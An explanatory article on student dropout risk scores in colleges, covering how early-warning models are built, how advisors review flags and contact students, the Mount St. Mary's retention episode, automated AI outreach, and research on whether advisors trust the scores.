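# Human review of student risk scores: how advisors act on them and what the record should contain

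## What is a student risk score, and what does it mean to review one?

A student risk score is a statistical estimate of the chance that a student will fail or leave before finishing. Colleges and schools compute these scores so staff can step in while the student is still enrolled. In the United States, roughly one in three undergraduates who start a bachelor's degree do not finish it within six years, according to *When AI Flags a Student in Trouble*, a July 2026 article in The EDU Ledger.

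The scores come from an early-warning system, which is software that uses student data to identify students who are likely to fail or leave and reports them to staff. The advisor is the staff member who reviews the report and deals with the student, though some institutions prefer "counsellor" or "coach". These systems were already common a decade ago. Burke, Parnell and colleagues interviewed staff at 25 US institutions for *Predictive Analysis of Student Data* (2017) and found that 23 of the institutions were building or improving such a system.

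### From records to a score

Leah, an invented student, is in the fifth week of her first term at a large public university. The admissions office already has her school grades and test scores, the registrar has her courses and credits, and the finance office has her aid package and unpaid balance. The learning platform, the website where instructors post material and students submit assignments, has a log of her clicks.

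Burke and colleagues sort such data into five groups: pre-enrolment data, academic data, survey answers about motivation and confidence, use of services such as tutoring, and engagement with campus life, including dining-hall visits and Wi-Fi use. Most of the predictive models they found used little beyond pre-enrolment and academic data, partly because the rest was kept on paper or in systems that did not connect to the student record. But according to *A Unified Survival Benchmark for Temporal Dropout Risk Prediction in Learning Analytics* (2026), clicks in the first four weeks and the number of active weeks predict dropout better than demographic background or earlier qualifications do.

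Turning Leah's records into a score requires records of former students whose outcomes are known. The software vendor EAB describes the procedure in its *Student Success Predictive Model Report* (2020), written for one university. EAB took the records of degree-seeking students who had started between August 2006 and September 2018 and looked for facts associated with staying until the next term. Fitting a model to past cases in this way is called training. EAB trained separate models for students at different stages, from those who had not yet enrolled to those with more than 120 credits, because a school grade average may be much more useful for predicting whether a newcomer will stay than whether someone about to graduate will.

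The technique was penalised logistic regression. Each fact *x* about the student gets a weight *b*, the model adds up the weighted facts, and a formula squeezes the sum *z* into a probability between 0 and 1:

*p* = 1 / (1 + e^(−*z*)), where *z* = *b*₀ + *b*₁*x*₁ + *b*₂*x*₂ + …

Training finds the weights that best fit the data on former students, and the penalty keeps those weights small so that the model does not fit chance patterns in the old data. In an example with invented weights, a typical newcomer at Leah's university has a *z* of 2.0, which corresponds to a 0.88 probability of returning next term. Two weeks with few logins lower Leah's *z* by 0.8, and her unpaid balance lowers it by another 0.7. That leaves her with a *z* of 0.5, or a 0.62 probability of returning.

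That number describes a group. EAB explains that a score of 0.7 means seven of ten students with that score are expected to persist, on average. Wisconsin computed a similar score for its schools on a scale of 0 to 100. The Wisconsin Department of Public Instruction's *WISEdash for Districts Dropout Early Warning System (DEWS) Dashboards* page explains that a student with a 60 had data much like those of earlier students who graduated on time 60% of the time. Both scales measure success, so a low number means high risk. Strictly speaking, a risk score is the chance of failing or leaving, so a higher number means higher risk. Leah's is 0.38. Many systems show the advisor only a band, such as high, medium or low.

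Institutions also differ in how often they update the score. Wisconsin did so twice a year. At Massey University in New Zealand, the system evaluated in *Stabilising Learner Trajectories* (Susnjak, Bakhshov and Mathrani, 2025) produces a new probability of completing the qualification for every student every day. Most early-warning systems still show who is at risk but not when the risk peaks (*An Auditable Policy-Simulation Framework for Student Dropout in Intervention-Free Data*, 2026), although an advisor with little time would want to know both.

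### From a score to a flag

A flag is the notice that staff receive when a score crosses a threshold or a student's record triggers a rule. The threshold is the risk score above which the system flags a student. Wisconsin drew its line at 78.5 on the graduation scale and allowed for each score's margin of error. A student counted as high risk only if the score plus the margin fell below 78.5, as low risk if the score minus the margin stayed above it, and as moderate risk if the range straddled the line. With a margin of 5 points, a 70 was high risk and a 75 was moderate. Schools could move the line to suit local conditions and resources. (The state stopped providing the scores in October 2023.)

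Institutions often set the threshold for flagging students according to their resources. The University of Oregon built a model to predict which incoming students would not return for their second term. *Predicting Risk Earlier* (Greenstein, Crider-Phillips and colleagues, 2023) lists the maximum number of students to identify as one of the design questions. In a test on the students who entered in 2021, the model identified 450. A threshold chosen this way reflects how many students advisors have time for, and the student ranked 451st is at almost the same risk as the one ranked 450th.

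Any threshold will misclassify some students. A false positive is a flagged student who would have stayed anyway, and a false negative is an unflagged student who leaves. Oregon's model produced both. Lowering a threshold reduces false negatives but increases false positives.

Leah's university flags every student with a risk score above 0.30. Her score is 0.38, so the next morning her name appears in the queue of her advisor, Martin. He is assigned 400 students, a caseload that The EDU Ledger gives as plausible for a large public university.

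Martin's queue also holds flags that no model produced. Some come from rule-based indicators, which respond to a stated condition. Wisconsin put any pupil who missed more than 20 days of school in a year in the high-risk tier for attendance. Three of the institutions that Burke and colleagues interviewed flagged students who had not swiped their identity card at any campus service in the first six weeks, and another had an advisor telephone students with good grades who requested a transcript, because they might be planning to transfer. Simple rules can predict dropout well. Bowers (2021), in *Early warning systems and indicators of dropping out of upper secondary school*, describes a comparison of 110 published dropout predictors. Chicago's "on-track" indicator, built from ninth-grade credits and low or failing grades in core subjects, was the most accurate of those that use a single year's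 data. Martin can also see at once why a rule produced a flag. Leah's score came from a weighted sum, so he has to guess what drove it unless the software displays the weights.

Other flags come from people. Eastern Washington University's *Early Warning System (EWS)* lets anyone with access to the staff software raise an alert about any student at any time, and about 80% of the academic concerns go to professional advisors. Unlike a model score, an instructor's alert contains a human observation, but it depends on somebody noticing a problem and reporting it. In *Supporting Student Success*, Hill and James (2026) told the board of McLennan Community College in Texas that 1,429 students finished the spring 2025 term in serious academic jeopardy and that staff had referred 142 of them for support. The college has since added automatic triggers for absences and for late or failed work.

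### Greensboro and Georgia State

The University of North Carolina at Greensboro was an early user of a system built around a model score. *Practitioner Perspectives on the Use of Predictive Analytics in Targeted Advising* (Klempin, Grant and Ramos, 2018) describes the system, drawing on a 2017 press report. The model used 80 variables to rank students by their likelihood of persisting, and the university divided them into ten risk bands. The variables included measures of preparation (test scores, the high school attended), measures of behaviour (class attendance, use of tutoring) and proxies for stress, such as the student's distance from home. Staff could run the model as often as weekly, and a student success team contacted the students at greatest risk.

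Deloitte's *Closing the achievement gap at the University of North Carolina Greensboro* (2018) adds that the enrolment management team built the model, all faculty, advisors and staff who worked with students saw the results, and the university could update the model annually. "Weekly" probably refers to running new data through the existing model, which changes the scores, and "annually" to retraining it on a new class, which changes the weights.

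Georgia State University in Atlanta began earlier, in August 2012, and is still the usual example. Its first system, developed with EAB, had more than 700 alerts based on over 2 million past grades. Georgia State University (2014) gave the example of nursing, where students needed at least a B+ in their first mathematics course to be on track to graduate, although the programme required only a C. That alert has the form of a rule, but its cut-off came from past data, so rules and models are harder to separate in practice than in theory. The university also hired 42 advisors, which cut the average caseload from more than 700 students to 300.

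By 2026 the system was generating more than 100,000 alerts a year. Each goes first to the student's advisor, who decides whether to respond with a phone call, a meeting, a text message or a routine email. Timothy Renick, who directs the university's National Institute for Student Success, told The EDU Ledger that the scores draw on majors, credit hours, grades, satisfactory academic progress and eligibility for financial aid. The early alerts use no data on race, ethnicity, mental health, economic background, postcode or behaviour on campus.

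Other institutions have included race in their models. Race or ethnicity was among the most influential predictors for new students in the model that EAB built in 2020. Oregon included race deliberately, arguing that its model allocates help, that need can follow existing inequities, and that a complex model can infer race from a postcode anyway. Georgia State's narrower set of predictors avoids some of these difficulties but leaves more for the advisor to find out. For example, a family crisis that has not yet affected a student's grades, credits or aid will not produce a flag.

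### What a reviewer has to decide

Human review here means that a person examines a flagged case before the institution acts on it and has the power to do something other than what the score suggests. Not every product allows this. EAB now sells an assistant that the company says "launches the right next step autonomously", without waiting for an advisor to log in. When an institution lets software message students directly, its outreach (contact that the institution starts) happens without review.

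Where review does take place, the score is supposed to be the starting point. The Wisconsin Department of Public Instruction's *Dropout Early Warning System (DEWS)* leaflet compared a flag to the "check engine" light on a car, a signal that someone should take a closer look. That closer look involves three separate questions, and a reviewer can easily answer one and assume the others are settled.

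Martin can check the facts behind Leah's risk score. If her unpaid balance is only a scholarship payment that arrived late, the score is too high. But whether she returns next term or leaves, her case alone can't show whether 0.62 was the right probability of her returning. Checking the model's probabilities requires comparing them with the share of students who return, among many with similar scores.

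**Does this student need help?** Even when a high risk score is accurate, the student may not need help. Leah, for example, might have a considered plan to move to a college nearer home. A student with a low score may be in serious difficulty but stay enrolled.

The score is least useful for deciding what help to give, because it predicts an outcome and does not identify what would change it. EAB warns its customers that the presence of a variable on its list of predictors "does not imply a causal effect". The number of credits a student is attempting was one of the strongest predictors in its model, so signing Leah up for another course might well improve her score, but it would not help her.

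*On the Actionability of Outcome Prediction* (Liu, Barocas and colleagues, 2023) uses a simple model to show how serious the problem is. Suppose that a student returns only if two hidden conditions hold: she has enough time to study, and she has mastered the prerequisites. Each condition fails independently in a quarter of students. The college can fix one condition per student, with financial aid for lack of time or tutoring for the prerequisites. Without help, 43.75% of students will leave: 18.75% lack only time, 18.75% lack only the prerequisites, and 6.25% lack both.

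If the college could predict perfectly who will leave and offered all of those students tutoring, it would keep the 18.75% of students who lack only the prerequisites, or three in every seven leavers. Offering them all aid instead would keep the same share. A diagnostic question that identifies students who have the time but lack the prerequisites predicts leaving much less well, because it misses everyone who is short of time, but it is worth more. If keeping a student is worth 1 and each intervention costs 0.2, then by the formulas that Liu and colleagues derive, the perfect prediction is worth 0.10 per student and the diagnostic question 0.175.

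They prove a more general version for outcomes that depend on several yes-or-no conditions: predicting the outcome is never the best guide to action unless a single decisive action exists. The model assumes that the college knows how the conditions combine to produce the outcome. Real colleges know less than this, but someone still has to find out which condition has failed, and at most institutions that is the advisor.

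Martin writes to Leah, and they meet. She tells him that her aid fell short and that she has taken night shifts to cover the difference. This is contextual information, meaning information an advisor learns about a student that is not in the model's data. The data showed an unpaid balance and a drop in logins, and the night shifts connect the two. Martin makes a referral, which means he sends her to another service, here the financial aid office. If she had shown him that the balance was a clerical error and that her studies were going well, he might have closed the flag without doing anything. That would have been an override, a decision to act against what the score suggests.

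In either case Martin has used independent judgement, because his conclusion rests on his own examination of the case and could have differed from the score. Rubber-stamping is accepting the score without an examination that could have changed the result. In a list of closed flags, it can look the same as careful agreement. An institution needs a review record to tell them apart. This is the stored account of what the reviewer saw, concluded, did and later learned, and its free-text part is the review note. Georgia State kept roughly this kind of record during a trial of intensive advising that began with its 2016 entrants. *Discretion in the Loop* (Schechtman, Brandon and colleagues, 2025) reports that after each meeting, advisors marked what they had done on a list of 20 possible interventions and could add a comment in their own words.

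## What does an advisor do after a high-risk flag?

An advisor with a list of flags has to decide which to open first, check each student's file, choose whether and how to get in touch, talk to the student, make any referral, find out whether the student went, and close the case. Most of the alerts covered in EAB's *Missed Connections* (2022) never led to a conversation. In the company's own alert systems, 51% of alerts led to outreach and 28% to a reply from the student. Faculty and staff raised those alerts, so the rates for flags from a model may differ.

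### Sorting the list and checking the file

According to EAB, offices that can't follow up on every alert usually rank students by number of alerts, by grades or academic standing, or by a model's prediction. At the University of Montana, advisors pull a list of students in the model's moderate and high bands, review it, and save it in the advising platform for later mailings. The *Student Success & Alerts Guide* for SJR State, a Florida college, describes charts of how many at-risk students and open alerts each advisor has, which managers use to balance the workload.

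In *UIA Summit Presentation*, Calhoun-Brown (2025), Georgia State's senior vice president for student success, argued that university rules already force students with very low grades to see an advisor, and that the best students come in unprompted. Calhoun-Brown expects gains in graduation to come from the "murky middle" of B and C students, whom nobody calls in. If that is right, an advisor who starts with the highest risk scores may run out of time before reaching the students a meeting would help most.

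For the file check, Seton Hall University offers its advisors a "30-second gut check", a look at a summary screen that compares the student with those who have succeeded in the same major. The University of Montana's *Predictive Analytics* guidance tells advisors to examine the other details they have about a flagged student, and warns that a single data point can change the prediction dramatically. Montana's model does not use advisors' notes. If Leah's university worked the same way, and a colleague had noted in September that her scholarship would arrive late, the unpaid balance would still lower her score, and Martin would have to open the file to learn why it was unpaid.

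Civitas Learning, another vendor, advises against dismissing a low predicted chance of staying when the student has a strong record. The company reasons that, because the long-term record is good, a recent change in behaviour has probably lowered the prediction, and the cause could be a family, financial or health crisis.

### Getting in touch

Sometimes the right response is to do nothing, such as when the file shows that the student paid the balance yesterday. Otherwise the advisor chooses between an email, a text, a call and a meeting. At Georgia State, an alert lets the advisor plan a response within 48 hours, according to *How a student-centred approach and data insights transformed Georgia State University*, published by New Zealand's Tertiary Education Commission. Some institutions choose the channel in advance. James Madison University's *Credit Reduction* page lists an email, a text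 and a phone call for students who drop five or more credit hours, and only a phone call for those who have signed up for few credits before term starts.

Email takes the least time and is the easiest to ignore. Custer (2026) reported in *Student Success and Public Trust* that student success administrators at a November conference said their institutions send too many emails and surveys. Automatic notices add to the volume. In addition to staff outreach, UW-Superior, a campus of the University of Wisconsin system, emails the student every time someone opens an alert and promises that a staff member will follow up soon. If nobody does, the student has good reason to ignore the next email.

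The sender and the wording seem to matter. EAB recommends that someone the student knows send a short message that gives the reason for writing, treats the difficulty as normal and links to a booking page. It reports that Campbell University improved its email response rate by 32% after rewording its messages. Coaches at the Catholic University of America, who introduce themselves early to students likely to struggle, get replies to 80% of their emails. EAB picked these cases to support its advice and describes no controlled comparison, so other colleges may not get the same results.

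### Talking about risk without labelling the student

Montana avoids the word "risk" in its bands. Its model gives each student a predicted support level, and the guidance suggests thinking of the university's safety nets, rather than the student, as at risk of failing. This wording is meant to avoid stereotype threat, the pressure people feel when they might confirm a negative stereotype about their group, which can harm their performance. Montana's model uses demographic information, so a student who sees "high support" could reasonably wonder how much her background contributed to it.

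University of Montana advisors are told to use the prediction to prepare for a meeting and to be careful about what is visible on the screen. They should not volunteer the data. If a student sees it or asks about it, the advisor should explain that it comes from the records of comparable students and describe how the university uses it.

The sample emails in the University of Montana's *UM Advisors Communication and Support Plan* follow the same approach. In the second week of term, low-support students get a reminder that their advisor is available, while moderate- and high-support students get an invitation to meet soon and hear about campus resources. Neither email mentions a prediction. But when an instructor has reported that a student is in danger of failing, the advisor's email names the course and mentions the alert.

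Tact can conflict with candour, because a student who later learns why she got the warmer invitation may feel misled. Calhoun-Brown argues that universities should tell students when they track activity on the learning platform and how they use the data. An institution can be both tactful and candid by explaining the system to everyone in advance, so that no advisor has to open a meeting with a risk score. EAB cites two universities that ask instructors to include a paragraph about alerts in the syllabus.

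In the meeting, open questions work better than reading out the indicators. In Seton Hall University's suggested script, the advisor asks what about a set of courses kept the student from getting the grade she wanted. Leah could answer that question by mentioning her night shifts. If Martin starts with her low login count and recommends tutoring, he may never hear about them. The quality of the conversation depends heavily on the advisor because, as Calhoun-Brown points out, universities spend large sums on advising without defining what an appointment should include.

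### Referrals, follow-up and closing the case

Martin refers Leah to the financial aid office, but she works nights and may not get there. Administrators at the conference Custer attended described support services that open only from nine to five, and students running between the bursar and the financial aid office for answers to urgent questions.

The advisor may also never learn the outcome of a referral. According to the University of Montana's *Navigate Early Alert Overview of Alert Reasons*, a financial referral opens a case with the Financial Education Program, which emails the student, and the person who made the referral later receives the outcome. The same is true of tutoring and career referrals. The person who makes a referral for food, housing or general wellness does not receive the outcome, presumably to protect the student's privacy, so an advisor who wants to know whether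 the student got help has to ask the student.

Some alerts do not open a case. When a Montana instructor reports that a student is in danger of failing, the system opens one. If the report is about poor attendance, low test scores or missing work, the system only emails the student, although under the guidance the advisor should still get in touch. Because these alerts leave no open case, it is hard to notice when an advisor has overlooked one.

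Advisors can close a case before anyone has solved the problem. A Montana advisor can close an "in danger of failing" case after discussing it with the student or after three attempts at contact, and must select an outcome and add comments. Without those entries, a count of closed cases would not show which students got help and which were never reached. Checking whether the student used a referral is a separate task, and the simplest way to make sure it happens is for the advisor to set a date for it before closing the case.

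### Campaigns and the hours they take

Advisors can also handle flags in groups by running a campaign, which is a planned round of outreach to students who share a problem. Georgia State runs its campaigns in the lulls between the start of term, midterms and the arrival of grades, when fewer students come in on their own. Timothy Renick told The EDU Ledger that advisors go down a list of students whose eligibility for financial aid will probably expire before they graduate. Because these students share a problem, advisors can prepare the same information and referrals for all of them.

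The University of Montana schedules such rounds throughout the term. Moderate- and high-support students meet with an advisor in weeks three and four to check in and write a plan for the semester, then revisit the plan in appointments in weeks six to eleven. All students get a message about registration and tutoring in week five. The university tells advisors who send mailings about tutoring to combine the prediction with a measure of performance, such as course grades, and to assume that a good share of the recipients don't need the message.

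Civitas Learning's *Engagement Opportunities* cautions that a campaign asking a large group of students to book appointments requires the capacity to see them.

Suppose Leah's university flags 20% of its students. Martin advises 400 students, so he has 80 cases. Reviewing the files at 15 minutes each takes 20 hours, and a 45-minute meeting with each student takes another 60. That is 80 hours, or two working weeks, before he has written an email, followed up on a referral or seen any of his other 320 students. Georgia State's largest college had one advisor for every 1,200 students in 2012, according to Calhoun-Brown. An advisor there would have needed 240 hours, or six weeks, for the same routine.

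In practice, much of this work doesn't happen. If EAB's rates applied to Martin's flags, he would contact 41 of the 80 students and hear back from 22, and meeting those 22 would take 16.5 hours. If he spent 30 seconds on each file, reviewing all 80 would take 40 minutes instead of 20 hours. An office can therefore report that an advisor reviewed every flag even when nobody had time to examine most of them.

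Administrators recognise the shortage. *The Priority?* (Flaherty, 2026) reports on *Inside Higher Ed*'s November survey of 271 student success administrators, most of them student affairs executives. Many said that their institutions struggle to collect and use student data and to find the money and staff capacity for new approaches. These are senior managers, and advisors might describe the problem differently. Administrators also reported data problems in the 2024 edition of the survey, when only 44% rated their institution very or extremely effective at collecting student success data, and 40% at analysing it, according to the summary in New America's *2024 Survey on Undergraduate Student Success Administrators*. Poor data and thin staffing make each other worse, since advisors lose time to incorrect flags and have less left for students who need help.

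### Using the information against the student

Information that helps an advisor support a student can also help an institution get rid of that student. A milder use is steering students out of difficult majors. Seton Hall University's script suggests looking at the courses a student does well in and discussing a "parallel plan", an alternative route to a degree and career. This can be kind when a student has already missed the grade a nursing programme requires. It is harder to defend when the only evidence is a prediction, because the prediction describes students with similar records, some of whom succeed. Mistakes are also hard to detect, since nobody finds out whether a student who left the major would have passed.

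Montana tells advisors not to deter students from a path based on the data alone. Renick told The EDU Ledger that Georgia State never uses its scores to keep a student out of a competitive major.

The best-known allegation of deliberate misuse comes from Mount St. Mary's University, a small Catholic university in Maryland. In January 2016 its student newspaper, the *Mountain Echo*, reported that the president, Simon Newman, had planned to remove 20 to 25 first-year students the previous autumn (republished by the free-speech organisation FIRE as *Mount President's Attempt to Improve Retention Rate*). New students took a survey at orientation, and its introduction described it as a way to learn about themselves, with "no wrong answers". The survey asked how often they had felt depressed or disliked and whether their families had financial difficulties, according to a former faculty member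 quoted in Scott (2016), *Mount St. Mary's president resigns in the wake of "bunnies" comment*.

The evening before the survey, Newman wrote to the provost: "My short term goal is to have 20-25 people leave by the 25th". The university had to report its enrolment to the federal government as of 25 September, and students who left before then would not count in its retention rate. Newman expected this to raise the rate by 4–5%.

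An institution's retention rate rises if any group of students who are less likely than average to return leaves before the count. If 300 students in a class of 400 return for a second year, the rate is 75%. If 25 of the 100 leavers go before the count, the rate becomes 300 out of 375, or 80%, although no additional student has stayed. The rate still rises if some of the predictions are wrong. If 5 of those 25 students would otherwise have returned, it becomes 295 out of 375, or almost 79%. An institution that cares only about the rate therefore has little reason to worry about false positives.

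Greg Murry, who directed the first-year programme, said he had warned Newman that the university might lose students who would have made it, and that Newman replied, "there will be some collateral damage". Murry also said, and another professor confirmed, that Newman told him to stop thinking of students as cuddly bunnies and that "You just have to drown the bunnies". Staff supplied no names by an extended deadline of 2 October, and the plan was not carried out.

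Newman denied ever trying to push out first-year students for doing badly. According to an Associated Press report in the Las Vegas Sun, he admitted and apologised for the remark about bunnies, but said the plan was to offer help to students at risk and a full refund to those who chose to leave. The board of trustees called the student newspaper's story a "deliberate mischaracterization". Newman then demanded the provost's resignation and dismissed two professors, whom the university later reinstated. He resigned on 29 February 2016.

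The emails are strong evidence of a numerical target, regardless of how much pressure Newman meant to apply. Even a polite invitation to leave could have done harm. Grace Wagler, a third-year student who had struggled badly at first, told Scott that she would have left if someone had said to her in her first year that the university was a poor fit. She stayed with the help of a faculty advisor.

*Drowning Bunnies or Saving Lives*, a response to the affair by a Virginia Commonwealth University administrator in The EvoLLLution, gives an example of the opposite use. The university's data showed that students who got a C in the first chemistry course could have trouble graduating in the subject. When students with a C went on to the second course, advisors sent them several messages encouraging them to attend tutoring. Another institution could have used the same list to suggest that these students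 change majors.

### Software that does not wait for the advisor

Vendors now offer to do much of this work automatically. EAB's *30 AI Use Cases for the Student Journey* (2025) lists what the company's Navigate360 platform can do, and the features vary widely in how much they leave to staff. The software can write an advisor a daily to-do list of priority students, and the advisor still decides what to do. It can also open a case when an instructor files a progress report, or refer a student to financial aid staff when it detects a problem, so that staff get involved only after the software has selected the next step.

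EAB's *Navigate360* page also describes an assistant for staff, which drafts messages and summarises student records, and two functions that deal with students directly. One is an assistant that answers students' questions at any hour. The other, the AI Smart Network, can contact a student who misses a step or stops responding, find out what is getting in the way, and report back to staff. EAB advertises savings of more than ten hours a week for each member of staff, but doesn't explain how it measured them. At that rate, Martin would save enough time in two weeks to review his 80 files. EAB's *Navigate360 FAQ* (2025) says that institutions can switch off any of the agents, and that the company can't guarantee its chatbots will never give unexpected answers.

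Speed is the main argument for direct contact. *5 Ways AI Is Reshaping Student Success* (Bay, 2026) reports that Austin Community College in Texas is rolling out a platform to about 46,000 students this autumn. The college's chancellor, Russell Lowery-Hart, wants a poor grade to immediately notify the student and offer a choice of tutoring times, including online tutoring right away. He argues that early alerts go through so many steps that help often arrives too late.

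At Georgia State, by contrast, "AI never responds to alerts," Renick told The EDU Ledger. The university has a chatbot for routine questions, but people write and check all its answers so that staff know what it tells students. Renick would not support AI-written replies even about aid deadlines or where to find chemistry tutoring, and he objects more strongly to them about choosing a major or dropping a course. If a student mentions mental health, the chatbot does not reply, and the message goes to a person in the Dean of Students Office. Federal law requires most college employees to report certain disclosures, such as sexual assault, and having a person respond also avoids the unsettled question of whether that duty extends to a chatbot or its vendor.

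Renick's argument is more convincing about accountability than about what chatbots can't do. A current chatbot could plausibly ask Leah what had changed and learn about the night shifts. But if it then advised her to drop a course, and she lost some of her aid as a result, the university would have given advice that no staff member had seen. A reminder about a missing form carries much less of that risk. The fair comparison for such messages is often no contact at all, since about half of the alerts in EAB's data led to no outreach.

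## Do advisors use and trust the scores?

Advisors were slower to take up risk-scoring software than their universities were. *Understanding the Impact of Data-Driven Tools on Advising Practice and Student Support* (Kyte, Atkins and colleagues, 2023) cites surveys in which the share of US universities using software to identify students at risk rose from 50% to 84% between 2013 and 2015. Most of the studies that drew on advisors' own accounts date from 2016 to 2018. They found that many advisors ignored the scores and that the staff who worked most closely with the tools trusted them least.

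### Opinions at nine colleges

Between March 2016 and February 2017, Klempin and colleagues interviewed staff at nine US public colleges that were considering, preparing or already using predictive tools. Of the 58 people who expressed a clear opinion, 14 were supportive, 21 were critical and 23 saw both benefits and problems. Nearly everyone who saw a benefit said the tools help a college direct its advising to the students who need it.

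| Group | Supportive | Mixed | Critical | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Administrators | 5 | 7 | 0 | 12 |
| Staff running the project | 7 | 10 | 3 | 20 |
| Advisors and other users | 2 | 6 | 18 | 26 |
| Colleges considering a tool | 2 | 4 | 1 | 7 |
| Colleges preparing a tool | 9 | 11 | 6 | 26 |
| Colleges using a tool | 3 | 8 | 14 | 25 |

Both supportive users worked at colleges that had not yet launched their tool. Klempin and colleagues suggest that people become more critical as they gain experience with the tools. That may be right, but they did not follow the same people over time, and more of the advisors came from colleges that were using a tool. Their counts imply that at least 15 of the 25 people at those colleges were advisors or other users, compared with at most 11 of the 33 people elsewhere. Some of the difference between colleges is therefore due to the jobs people held.

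The most common concern, raised by 26 people, was validity, meaning whether the data and predictions capture a student's actual risk. One advisor had seen a student with a grade average of 3.9 out of 4 marked as being at high risk of not graduating. Another student, with a 2.1, had passed the general education courses but could not pass a class in the major, and was marked low risk. The advisor guessed that the model gave general education a lot of weight but had no way to check, and concluded that whether a student was marked high, medium or low "does not matter".

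Neither case proves the model was wrong. A student with a 3.9 GPA may be about to transfer or run out of money. The low-risk rating is harder to defend, since a student who can't pass classes in the major will not graduate in it. The advisor saw only a risk band, without the reasons for it, and so could not tell whether a surprising rating was useful or wrong.

*Fairness Theatre* (2026) describes colleges that use a vendor's system and can neither see why the model gave a student a particular score nor change how the model works.

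Twenty-three people, including some of those 26, had trouble interpreting the scores. Fifteen wanted more training, including an advisor who had seen the dashboard's list of risk factors but did not know what to do about one when meeting with a student. Nearly all the requests for training came from colleges that had not yet launched their tool, while all 17 people who doubted the predictions themselves worked at colleges that had launched one.

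Sixteen people raised ethical concerns. Seven feared that a label would lead staff to steer students out of a major or college, and three worried that the scores would lend authority to racial bias. Six thought the tools would damage their relationship with students or devalue their judgement. One advisor in a focus group said that "the software doesn't have common sense."

### Before and after a dashboard

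Opinions are weak evidence of what people do at work. Kyte and colleagues came closer to measuring use by surveying advisors at a large public university in 2017, before it launched an advising dashboard, and again in 2018. The dashboard counted each student's risk factors, such as a falling grade average, and did not produce a score from a predictive model. Of the university's about 150 advisors, 58 answered both surveys, and 33 of those 58 said they used the dashboard at least occasionally.

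In the surveys, advisors reported how often they used student data outside appointments, whether they contacted students first, and how often they discussed subjects such as academic support and wellbeing. None of these measures changed significantly, either among all 58 advisors or among the 33 users.

This is better evidence against a large change than against a small one. With 58 pairs of answers, the study had an 80% chance of detecting an average change of about 0.37 standard deviations (a measure of how much the changes vary between advisors). With 33 pairs, the change would have to be about 0.5 standard deviations to have the same chance of being detected, so the study could easily have missed a modest improvement among users. The advisors were also reporting on their own behaviour, and the study had no comparison group.

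The researchers then interviewed 27 advisors. Nine did not know the dashboard, 13 knew it but did not use it, and five used it. The researchers chose interviewees to cover a range of familiarity with the dashboard, so these numbers can't be read as a usage rate. The survey figure of 33 out of 58 is a better estimate, though advisors who answer two surveys about their work and technology may be more enthusiastic than their colleagues.

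Most of the reasons for not using the dashboard were practical. Of the 18 advisors who knew it, 10 said it repeated information they could get more easily elsewhere, and about half of all interviewees preferred reports and spreadsheets they had made themselves. Large caseloads left little time to learn a new system. Twenty advisors remembered learning earlier tools that the university soon replaced or withdrew, and many therefore decided to wait. One advisor said most colleagues were waiting for somebody to fix the dashboard's problems, but the university had not significantly modified it by the time the study came out.

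Distrust played a smaller part than at the nine colleges. Four advisors doubted the accuracy of the data and two found the flags unclear. One objected to the dashboard counting a recent change of major as a risk factor. The advisor accepted that changing major could delay graduation, but considered it a normal part of college and was unsure about contacting a student with three flags if one was for changing major. This advisor could see the reason for the flag and still disagreed with it, so explaining a score may help advisors judge it without making them more likely to act on it.

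Advisors also did not think they were short of data. When they described the difficulties of their job, they mentioned university policies and procedures 65 times and caseloads 42 times, but they never mentioned the availability of data.

### Software that advisors bypassed

Advisors at an urban public university made even less use of their risk scores. Jones (2018), in *Advising the whole student*, interviewed 14 of them, each responsible for about 300 students. Their software rated every student's risk of not graduating in the chosen programme as low, moderate or high, but none of them used the ratings strategically. They found it easier and more effective to read the transcript, talk to the student and rely on their experience.

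Some advisors did not trust the data, which they had found to be incomplete or wrong. Others objected on principle, including one who did not want "a predetermined notion about a student I've never met". Advisors also worried that the ratings would tempt them to neglect the highest-risk students, who take the most time, in favour of students who were easier to help.

Some of these advisors said managers had logged their use of the software in its first year and reprimanded them for using it too little. A few responded by logging in and clicking around. An institution therefore can't prove that its advisors review the scores from logs alone, because a log can show that an advisor opened a page but not that the advisor considered what was on it.

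In other places, the institution discouraged use. For *Understanding Academic Advising Practice*, a Michigan State University dissertation, Dumont (2021) interviewed advisors at a large university given the pseudonym Amey State. They used its new student success system almost entirely to book appointments. Some remembered hearing at its launch that they should not trust its data, and one was instructed to use only the calendar. Another spent part of a summer working out which results predicted success in her subject, then learned that the system could not handle the indicators she had designed. A third wanted training on what a "yellow" risk rating meant.

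These advisors were not hostile to technology. They mentioned more than 30 programs and tools that they used regularly, and they praised the electronic student folder that the university had built. Ithaka S+R's *Findings from MAAPS*, on a trial of intensive advising, reports that the participating universities other than Georgia State also struggled to set up early data systems for their advisors.

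### Has the picture changed?

More recent surveys cover advising platforms and generative AI, so they offer only indirect evidence about risk scores. Tyton Partners' *Career Readiness and Financial Pressures at the Forefront of Student Support* (2025) reports on a survey of more than 3,000 students, advisors, faculty and administrators. Only 10% of frontline staff used generative AI for their work, and 3% used the AI features in their advising software. The reasons for this low use included distrust, lack of training and poor integration with other systems, much as in the older studies.

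Every Learner Everywhere's *Data Shows Student Support Is Central to Higher Ed’s Future*, an article about the same survey, reports that course registration was the use of AI most popular with staff and that almost nobody wanted automated mental health counselling. AI use has probably grown since then. Tyton Partners announced the next edition, *Driving Toward a Degree 2026* (2026), with the line "Higher Ed Turns to AI".

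Better accuracy alone may not persuade advisors to use risk scores. *AdvisorX* (2025) studied how advisors viewed a chatbot that drafts replies to students' questions. When a student was in danger of failing a course, most advisors thought the draft was accurate but wanted to write the reply themselves, because the situation was complex and urgent and the student needed human contact. An advisor might also believe a risk score and still not want it to shape the conversation.

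Ford's *Using Advising Technology to Deliver Holistic Support for Undergraduate Students* (2026) gives a more favourable account of one university's advising platform. Advisors there said the platform reduced their administrative work and helped them prepare for meetings. They adopted it most readily where it filled a clear gap, worked with existing systems and matched what their school expected of them. Most of these conditions were missing in the study by Kyte and colleagues. However, only 20% of the 500 advisors invited to take Ford's survey replied, and satisfied users may have been more likely to respond. Integration also remains a problem. The Gates Foundation, a major funder of advising reform, says in its newsletter *Postsecondary Success Notes* (2026) that student information is often scattered across many systems.

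Administrators are still optimistic. In the November 2026 survey that Flaherty reported, nearly seven in ten saw significant or transformative potential for AI to improve students' dealings with administrative and campus services, although many had not yet seen any benefit to students. The gap Klempin and colleagues found between administrators and advisors has probably not closed, but we can't be sure because the two groups answered different questions in these surveys.

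### Is it reasonable to ignore a score?

Advisors can have good reasons to ignore the scores. A score describes a group of similar students, while the advisor can talk to the individual. If the software gives no explanation, checking a surprising score takes time that the advisor could spend with a student. If the advisor's own spreadsheet already lists the same students, the advisor loses nothing by ignoring the score.

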